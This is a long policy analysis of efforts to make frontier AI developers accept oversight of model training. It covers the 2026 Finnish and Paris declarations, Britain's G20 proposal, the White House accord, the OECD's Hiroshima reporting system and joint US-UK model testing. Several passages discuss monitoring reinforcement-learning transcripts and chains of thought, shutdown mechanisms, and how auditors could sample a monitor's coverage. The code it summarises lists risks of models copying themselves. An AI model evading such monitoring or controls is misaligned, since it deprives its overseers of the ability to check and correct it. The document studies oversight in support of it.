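The broadest statement of support so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued during the week of the UN General Assembly. It is dated 21 September 2026 and lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published it the next day, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 by then. A few days before the statement, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called for a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026).

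The signatories made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
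3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, the Netherlands and Singapore signed, as did the Nordic countries other than Sweden. So did Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. South Korea and Taiwan are also missing from the Finnish list. The group therefore included a large market, through the Commission, and one crucial equipment maker, through the Netherlands, but no government with authority over a leading developer.

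The demands mostly concern release. A company could meet the first by testing a finished model, even if it did little to supervise the months of training before that. The third could apply earlier, since a model may cross a capability threshold during training, but the signatories only proposed to explore it. They also offered no benefit that a non-signatory would miss, so the call is far from a club standard, under which members reserve benefits for those who comply.

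France hosted its own meeting seven weeks later. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch copy lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Nine companies also signed, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only six of these countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and includes a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The official Dutch list seems more reliable.

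The Paris commitments went further on training requirements than the September call. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That includes models a company never sells, which much of existing law doesn't cover. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities.

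But each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards. A developer could keep the same promise by doing a lot in France, where the EU's AI Act applies, and much less in Britain, which has no law specific to frontier AI. Independent evaluation is also limited to what is appropriate and proportionate, which the text does not define. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it contained no shared limits on risk.

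Only five of the 20 countries on the Finnish list signed in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany and the European Commission, which would bring most of the market, are on the Finnish list but did not sign in Paris. Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris text. These differences are weak evidence of hostility, because the texts are compatible and leaders miss meetings for ordinary reasons. But no single document yet commits all the allied governments that a club without the United States would need.

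The Netherlands stands out because it signed both declarations and hosts ASML. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch cabinet sent parliament a plan to control the country's reliance on foreign powers in AI, and sought partners beyond the United States and China. Seeking partners is not an offer to withhold ASML's lithography machines from countries that refuse a training standard, and neither declaration mentions doing so.

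### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to bring these groups together during its presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, presented the country as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He then told the UN General Assembly that he would seek common global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026).

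Burnham made the plan more specific on 30 November, when he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

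The guardrail on independent checks could matter most for training. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be embedded in the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An inspector inside a laboratory can see how it supervises a model during reinforcement learning, which a test of the finished product can't show. Liam Byrne, the member of parliament who posted the transcript, asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but it falls well short of an agreement to admit inspectors.

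The G20 includes both the United States and China, which the most ambitious version of the club would need. But it normally acts by consensus, so either could block a demanding standard. Taiwan isn't a member, and the Netherlands has a permanent seat only through the EU. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disputes inside the British government and warnings from technology companies as obstacles. It also describes Burnham's precedent, Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown's partners shared a crisis whose damage they could already measure, whereas Burnham is asking governments to act on a forecast, and AISI described the outlook as highly uncertain in its letter to him.

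Britain has also chosen to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. This protects British companies from bearing a cost alone, but Britain enters negotiations with no rule for others to match and no penalty it could already apply. A law with a minimum-participation clause, which would delay its effect until enough countries joined, would give British companies similar protection and make Britain's offer more credible.

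### The American position

American policy has moved towards more government involvement during 2026 but has not placed a legal duty on developers. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless described the result as a licensing system in practice, because the government then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. This system shows that Washington can restrain a developer quickly, but it is awkward for allied negotiators because it gives them no published text to match.

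The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits, and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The companies also agreed to scrutiny by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

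*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the free-market Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step but found that it left other questions of frontier governance unanswered. If independent auditors examine how a company controls its models under the accord, allied governments in a club could ask for the same audits, and the company would pay for them only once. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that breaks its commitments faces little more than embarrassment.

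The United States has so far stayed out of the allied declarations, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris declaration, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore promised foreign governments a way to shut down models during training, and two of their closest American competitors have not. Harmonization is supposed to close such gaps between competitors, though this one is small and little money is at stake so far.

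### What the developers want

Two of the leading developers have asked for international rules, in terms that also suit their businesses. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety standards, spread the economic benefits of AI among themselves and cooperate on defence. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, and the advantage of joining over staying out would steadily grow.

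This is very close to a club in the economists' sense, with hardware as the main benefit that members can withhold. Members' obligations are its weak point for overseeing training. At home, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could then block or deter deployment. Apart from security rules, most of these measures apply once there is a model to test. A coalition that copied them abroad would harmonize the checks at the end of training but leave the training itself to each company. Amodei later proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research, which comes closer to filling this gap.

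OpenAI's version puts more weight on the development process. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national rules in the United States and compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk and preserving human control. These rules and approaches would also determine when development should slow or stop, even if that meant less progress in capabilities. Lehane wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent, and that the United States should establish credible standards at home before trying to lead abroad.

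Both companies would gain commercially. Denying chips to China holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not it makes anyone safer. Compatible standards save a company from running separate tests for every country. OpenAI had already begun monitoring its Astra model's complete transcripts, including chains of thought (a model's written intermediate reasoning), so a law requiring this would add little work for OpenAI but might add a lot for a less careful rival. Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to the few best-funded laboratories, which limits the advantage OpenAI would gain over small companies.

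The companies' interest in a common rule does not make the proposals wrong. A club needs some companies to prefer a common rule to no rule, and developers that already pay for oversight are the most likely to do so. Their interest becomes a problem when companies choose the rule's content, because they are likely to favour a standard that describes what they already do. Governments should ask whether the standard would have changed any recent training run at the companies that support it.

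### Why competitors can't simply agree among themselves

In the United States, the Sherman Act is an obstacle to developers signing a contract to slow down together, which might otherwise be quicker than waiting for a dozen governments. The law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a pact between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. If three developers each promise to delay their next model by six weeks on the condition that the others do too, their agreement looks a lot like such a pact, whatever the motive.

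Even public statements carry some legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim may well fail, since companies can hold the same opinion without agreeing on anything, but defendants have to pay lawyers and hand over documents long before a court rules. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

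A law removes most of the antitrust risk. If Congress or the European Parliament requires a pause for outside evaluation, each developer can comply without making an agreement with its rivals. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, so developers can jointly ask for a rule that they couldn't safely adopt by contract. Signing an agreement at the White House gives much weaker protection, because informal government approval doesn't normally exempt it from antitrust law.

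The antitrust obstacle is greatest for the most expensive kinds of oversight. Competitors often write technical standards together, and a shared method for monitoring a model's reasoning would probably be lawful if any company could use it and remained free to release what it liked. But an agreement to delay restricts output directly, so voluntary standards will tend to cover cheap monitoring and leave out pauses, even if every company involved would accept a pause. Antitrust law doesn't excuse a developer from acting alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed its pretraining run.

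### The countries outside a coalition of democracies

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan accepts Amodei's case for binding regulation but rejects his choice of coalition members. Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances. Many developing countries are especially exposed because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyber defences. Yet in Amodei's essay they appear only as recipients of benefits the coalition might share.

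Ryan also argues against a closed group because inspectors need to go where the risks are, including countries the members don't trust, and because governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and international nuclear safeguards covered rivals as well as friends. Ryan would start with a UN process on verification, drawing on lessons from arms control, and give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards. A body broader than any one coalition would have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

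In Amodei's essay, membership can grow until, ideally, it includes the whole world. This answers the complaint about permanent exclusion better than the complaint about authorship, because countries that join later would accept standards the founders had already written. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and help keep chips from adversaries. China is unlikely to accept those terms, so the coalition would probably stop growing before it included the country where inspection matters most.

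However, a training requirement doesn't need universal membership to start working. Only a few countries host frontier developers, and a rule that bound American companies would reduce the danger to Kenya even if Kenya signed nothing. Ryan also acknowledges that broad negotiations can go badly. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should begin designing verification early. A small group could do that too, and could give exposed countries a vote on the standards from the start, even if they had no market or chip factory to offer. The September call, which Kenya and South Africa signed, at least promises every region access to trusted evaluation.

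### Pooled development as a bargaining chip

Researchers at Oxford have proposed that mid-sized economies pool their resources and develop advanced AI together. This would give a club without the United States more bargaining power. Members whose hospitals and banks depend on an American model might not dare to exclude its developer. If they had a substitute of their own, they would lose less by excluding the developer, and their threat to do so would be more believable.

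The substitute would only need to be good enough for a hospital to switch to it for a year, even if the best American model were better.

Six economies that together produce $35 trillion could easily afford a single training run. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier cost estimates completes 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140 million, and renting the cluster for a whole year costs about $1.75 billion. Rent is only part of the full price, because a developer also pays for staff, data, failed experiments and the computing to serve its customers. Kaplan's account of recent progress, in which better algorithms matter more than larger runs, suggests that the scarcest resource would be researchers who know how to train a frontier model, most of whom already work for the companies the project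 is meant to replace.

Unless it used less capable chips, the project would still depend on hardware designed in the United States, so the US government could slow it down. The project would also add another competing developer. Governments that own a laboratory have a reason to regulate it leniently, particularly if it is behind its competitors, and outsiders would suspect them of writing the training standard to suit it. The members could reduce that suspicion by applying the standard to their own project first and letting foreign inspectors verify compliance. This would also give the members evidence of what the oversight costs, which no government currently has.

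For the next few years, members would probably get less leverage from threatening to build their own models than from being able to buy from another supplier. They could get part of that leverage by paying to keep a second supplier's model ready in hospitals and other essential services. This could be an open-weight model that they run on their own machines. A backup would protect them from a sudden loss of service, but it would give them no say over how the second supplier trained its model unless the training requirement also applied to that supplier.

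## The G7 Hiroshima code and its reporting system

A club that wanted one training requirement for every supplier could base it on the G7's code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The leaders of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the EU taking part) agreed on the code in October 2023. The United States endorsed it, but has not endorsed the Finnish or Paris declarations.

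Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the leaders' summit in May, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. The leaders issued the code on 30 October, less than six months later. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) compared the code with the members' national policies and found that they already fitted together well. This probably explains why the leaders could issue it so quickly, since it didn't oblige any government to change a law.

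Later presidencies worked on reporting and on recruiting supporters, according to the timeline in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Under Italy in 2024, ministers asked the OECD, a policy forum of mostly rich countries, to find ways to monitor how companies apply the code. Canada's presidency in 2025 turned to AI adoption and used the code as the basis for building public trust. France's presidency in 2026 hosted the launch of a simpler reporting form, though the code still has the same 11 actions. Japan also set up a Friends Group of supportive governments, which grew from 49 countries and regions in May 2024 to 66 in March 2026.

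### What the code asks of developers

Five of the actions bear on training.

| Action | What it asks for | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risks across the lifecycle | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks during development, with internal and independent external testing | Which tests to run, and what result would stop a training run |
| 5. Governance | Adopt and disclose risk management policies | What the policies say |
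| 6. Security | Protect model weights, algorithms and servers, including from insiders | How strong the protection must be |
| 8. Research | Give priority to research on safety | How much to spend |
| 11. Data | Manage the quality of training data; protect personal data and intellectual property | What counts as good enough |

The other six cover monitoring after release, public reporting, sharing information, labelling AI-generated content, using AI for global problems, and technical standards.

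Action 1 comes closest to a training requirement. It calls for testing at several checkpoints in a model's life and for records that let someone trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind it. The risks it lists include models that copy themselves or train other models. But it calls only for "appropriate measures". A developer that has a second model monitor the whole of reinforcement learning could say it follows Action 1, and so could one that runs a few days of tests halfway through training and a few more at the end.

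### How the OECD collects reports

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in an eligible country, broadly one that belongs to the OECD or has adopted its AI principles. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest outside study of the system, says the first version of the form had 39 questions in seven sections. Many questions ask whether or how an organisation does things like test a model before it leaves development or look for insider threats.

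The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that staff don't assess the substance of the answers, and that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. The OECD publishes each report in full and expects a new one at least every 12 months.

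The only sanction is removal from the list. The OECD may delist an organisation that reports late, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts contrary to what it reported. But nobody checks the answers, so the OECD would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist or a whistleblower.

Published accounts give several different totals for participation. The OECD's dated list of reports makes it possible to reconcile them.

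| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 20 | Organisations from 10 countries that tried out a draft form between July and September 2024 |
| 19 | Reports published by 23 April 2025, after the launch that February |
| 20 | Reports published by 28 May 2025 |
| 24 | Reports published by 18 November 2025 |
| 25 | Reports published by the end of 2025 |
| 31 | Reports made on the new form between June and September 2026 and published on 2 October |
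| 35 | Reports published in 2026 by 19 November |

The 20 pilot participants differ from the 20 organisations that published reports in 2025. The *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists participants from Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland, but no organisation based in those countries published a report in 2025.

The OECD gives two figures for the number of reports covered by its analysis of the first round. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives 25, while the abstract of the analysis itself, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, gives 20. The lower figure must be right, because the OECD released the analysis in September 2025 and the last five reports of that year arrived between October and December.

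### What the reports revealed

The 2025 analysis found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that larger companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Many organisations tested their systems by attacking them. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* reports that several also found the reporting process useful internally, because it got their technical, legal and executive teams to talk to each other. These findings are based on the organisations' own accounts.

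Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people from the wider AI community and interviewed people who had designed or used the reporting system. They found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Organisations often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and those that described safety tests rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some wrote about a particular model and others about the whole company, which made the reports harder to compare. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, since a company can answer "Does your organization do X?" without explaining how.

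The revised form, launched on 28 May 2026, addresses some of this. It combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. It also separates model developers from companies that build applications or only use them, and adds questions about AI agents. But its main purpose was to attract smaller organisations. The OECD (2026) described the changes as extending the system beyond large model developers, which is nearly the opposite of what a frontier training requirement needs.

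The 31 reports from the summer of 2026 reflect that choice. Nine, including one from the Paris public transport operator RATP, came from France, which had produced none the year before. In early results published on 1 December, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight described assessing the whole system around a model, including its tools and the data it can reach. Such practices would have been harder for a regulator to count under the old form. The full analysis will include reports submitted up to 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

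### One report against one action

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little a developer can put in its answers. Most of the questions about Action 1 are in the first two sections of the form, which have 16 questions in total. Anthropic answered 15 of these by referring the reader to the Transparency Hub on its website or to documents linked from it. It answered "yes" to the remaining question, on whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks.

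One question is how the developer tests whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. Anthropic answers with a single sentence that names a section of the Hub. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) itself gives more detail. For instance, it explains that OpenAI scores models in several risk categories and requires safeguards for those that score "High".

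A regulator could learn from Anthropic's report that the company has a policy for scaling up its models safely, teaches it to new staff, publishes safety documentation with each model release and exchanges information about threats with other developers. The report omits how much of a model's reasoning anyone monitored during training, at which checkpoints Anthropic ran its tests, and whether a result had ever made it change or stop a run, and a regulator could not tell from the report whether its answers were true.

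Most of the answers link to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page. By July 2026, that page described how the company complies with SB 53, which California enacted five months after the report. Without an archived copy, a regulator can't tell what the page said when the company submitted its answers in 2025.

Anthropic publishes far more about safety than most developers, so its thin 2025 report is weak evidence that it does little on safety. It submitted another report in 2026, using the new form. But the OECD accepted the 2025 report as complete, and a careless developer could have submitted one just like it.

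### The code as a club standard

Nobody looks for breaches of the Hiroshima code, and no government closes its market to a company that commits one. In the developer example, this means the chance of being caught (*d*) and the share of profit at stake (*s*) are both close to zero, so a company that cares only about profit will take only steps that pay for themselves.

Reporting is one of those steps. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours. At the $150 an hour used earlier for expert reviewers, completing it costs at most $600, while the example of expert review during training costs $900,000 a week. Microsoft's 60-page report must have taken far longer, but the cost was still trivial for the company. A long list of participants is therefore poor evidence that developers would accept expensive oversight.

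The code also has no threshold that separates frontier developers from other organizations. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, filed a 14-page report in the first round, four pages longer than Anthropic's, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions. Since a school could complete the form, it is unlikely to require much information about supervising reinforcement learning.

Companies face no penalty for staying out either. Meta and xAI appear in neither year's list. In May 2026 the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new form, including Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. None of these four had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November, though they could still meet the January cut-off.

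Even the annual reporting rule seems to be loosely applied. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had passed the 12-month limit without reporting again, and their old reports were still listed. The OECD was replacing the form for part of that time and may have chosen to be lenient. One of the nine, TELUS Digital, may also have relied on a new report from its parent company.

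The code gives a club a shared vocabulary. Governments with very different laws have accepted the same list of what developers should do, and four of the leading American companies have answered the same questions about it. Because the governments already agree that developers should test during development, negotiators could spend their time on how much testing to require.

### Does voluntary reporting prepare the ground for law?

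Defenders of the system value this groundwork highly. Business at OECD, which represents employers at the OECD, supports a common format in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) because it makes companies' measures easier to compare and helps national rules work together. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe a general movement in AI governance from non-binding principles towards binding law, and see the code as a bridge between different legal systems. A company that has already assigned staff to answer the questions should also find a legal duty less disruptive.

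The overlap with European law provides some evidence for this view. CeSIA, the French group that criticised the Paris declaration, compared the new form with the AI Act and its code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the form's questions concern matters that the European rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with them. The aligned questions therefore make up about 46% of the whole form.

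But so far, voluntary reporting seems to have benefited from legislation more than it has contributed to it. The same article recommends that companies reuse evidence gathered for the AI Act when filling in the form. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the code existed. Voluntary reporting may still help countries that have no such law, such as Japan and Britain, if their governments intend to pass one. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of the code's community of supporting organisations, welcomed the reports in 2025 but still urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

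### Three upgrades

**Reference in national law.** A G7 member could require every developer above an agreed threshold to file a report and make a knowingly false answer an offence. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose a gentler version, in which governments work the code's principles into national standards. Either way, the law would have to add detail to the code. If it only required developers to follow the code, courts would have to decide what "appropriate measures" means for a training run, and courts in different countries would decide differently. The law should instead require particular facts, such as the share of reinforcement learning transcripts that a monitor read and the dates of tests during training. It should also refer to a fixed version of the form, because few parliaments would let the G7 change their criminal law by revising the form.

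**Conditions on public procurement.** Governments could buy AI only from developers that report and meet a set standard. This needs no new regulator, and it makes *s* greater than zero. Public purchasing amounts to roughly 13% of economic output in OECD countries. The US-led club accounts for about 67% of an American developer's profit, so if AI sales followed the same pattern, the club's public buyers would account for about 9%. If half of all breaches were caught, a developer that cheated would expect to lose a little over 4% of its profit. That is enough to secure cheap monitoring, but only about half the 8% cost in the developer example, even if no customers elsewhere switched to rivals. Governments would also be tempted to waive the condition for a model that their tax offices or armies already depended on.

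**Outside verification.** The OECD already reserves the right to ask for supporting information that it doesn't publish, so confidential checks would fit its rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives an overview of the many ideas from American governments and companies about who might carry them out. Government testing institutes could also do some of the checks.

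Auditing a precise claim can take little work, while an answer like "we take appropriate measures" can't be audited at all. Suppose a developer reports that a monitor read every transcript from a training run, but it skipped one in ten. An auditor who picks 50 transcripts at random has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one that the monitor missed. If the monitor skipped only one in a hundred, the auditor would need about 300 transcripts for a 95% chance. This works only if the auditor draws from a complete log that the developer hasn't edited, and it shows that the monitor ran, not that it noticed anything important.

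Verification could also drive participants away. Those in the first round strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their objection is reasonable while reporting is voluntary, because a company that admits a weakness looks worse than one that stays silent. A legal duty to report would prevent companies from staying silent, but it would be excessive for an organisation such as a preparatory school. The OECD could keep the short form for most organisations and add a verified annex that member governments would make compulsory for the few developers above a threshold. The new form already has different questions for model developers, so the annex would need only a threshold and a list of facts to report.

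## Joint testing by national AI institutes

A verified annex would need inspectors whom several governments trust. Britain and the United States had the beginnings of such a team in 2024, when their national AI institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British institute, AISI, is part of the government, and the American one, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

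### The 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told UK Parliament (2024) that she and US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo had signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. In the text, published in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, the two countries' institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, test at least one publicly accessible model together, and collaborate on research. Governments usually choose "intend" when they don't want to create legal duties. No company signed the memorandum, so it gave neither institute a right to examine anything.

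The institutes depended on developers for access to unreleased models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI relied on a looser promise that leading companies had made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

The US and UK institutes first jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They ran "separate but complementary tests" in parallel, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. For biology, only the American results were published. The American institute used a language model to grade answers in the safeguard tests, and the technical report includes the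 grader's instructions (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In December the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In some of AISI's tests, o1 acted as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

Dividing the work like this saves effort, but it means the institutes can't always check each other. If the American biologists had misjudged the Claude model, no published British result would have shown it.

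Neither institute could stop or delay a release. They published their findings on the Claude model on 19 November, four weeks after customers had started using it. Their influence came from telling developers about problems they would want to fix. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. AISI also reported weaknesses to OpenAI. Fixes like these make a product safer, but they don't require a developer to change how it supervises the next model's training.

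### The renamings and the technology deal

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, and the US institute became CAISI. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

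The partnership survived both changes. In September 2025 the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, under which the institutes were to work together on measurement and exchange staff. That December, Washington suspended work on the deal over trade disputes unrelated to model testing. CAISI still hosted AISI and other foreign institutes in San Diego that month. Scientists can keep working together during such disputes, but governments can use a programme as leverage when it is part of a trade deal.

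### The American request of September 2026

In September 2026, AISI lost access to some American models before their release. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations, without giving it to AISI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, which AISI has tested |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
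| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has withdrawn the request |

According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic had released without submitting it to AISI. The model specialises in cybersecurity and the life sciences, two areas that AISI tests. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, but the explanation that emerged two weeks later suggested that the government was responsible.

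*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners got the models, and claimed the first look "because they're American companies". The first reason is plausible for a model that is good at hacking, since a government could use the extra time to repair its own networks. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) similarly linked the request to White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models. This concern would justify a head start of some weeks, but it doesn't explain why an ally's testers should be a danger.

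The request clearly affected Mythos 5.1, but it is harder to establish which other models it affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood it to cover Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna as well. Those models had already launched when Politico published its story, so AISI stood to lose testing time before the launch and any special access, such as a version without safeguards. The official also said that American policy had been to review every new frontier model first. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with it.

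*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story from 12 October, relayed the Telegraph's report that American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration. Neither company had commented, nor had President Trump's representatives. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and wrote that access now extended to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Telegraph's story appeared forty days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, but the White House may have changed its mind before the story appeared.

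### Why allied testing depends on Washington

Butcher describes the American intervention as an order, while the reports based on Politico describe a request. Anthropic had good reason to treat even a request from the White House as more than a suggestion, because the US government had used export controls against two of its models in June. AISI had no comparable leverage over Anthropic, because developers let it test their models voluntarily.

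A British law making pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would have worked for Opus 5.5, but not for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The European Commission can likewise demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act, but only if the company places the model on the European market. If Washington used export controls to forbid a company from sharing a model, the company would have to either break American law or give up foreign sales, and it would almost certainly give up the sales, at least for a while.

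Foreign ownership creates the same problem for a laboratory in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, yet the Telegraph listed it among the developers whose models AISI could test again. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so DeepMind may never have stopped sharing its models, but its American parent would face the same pressure.

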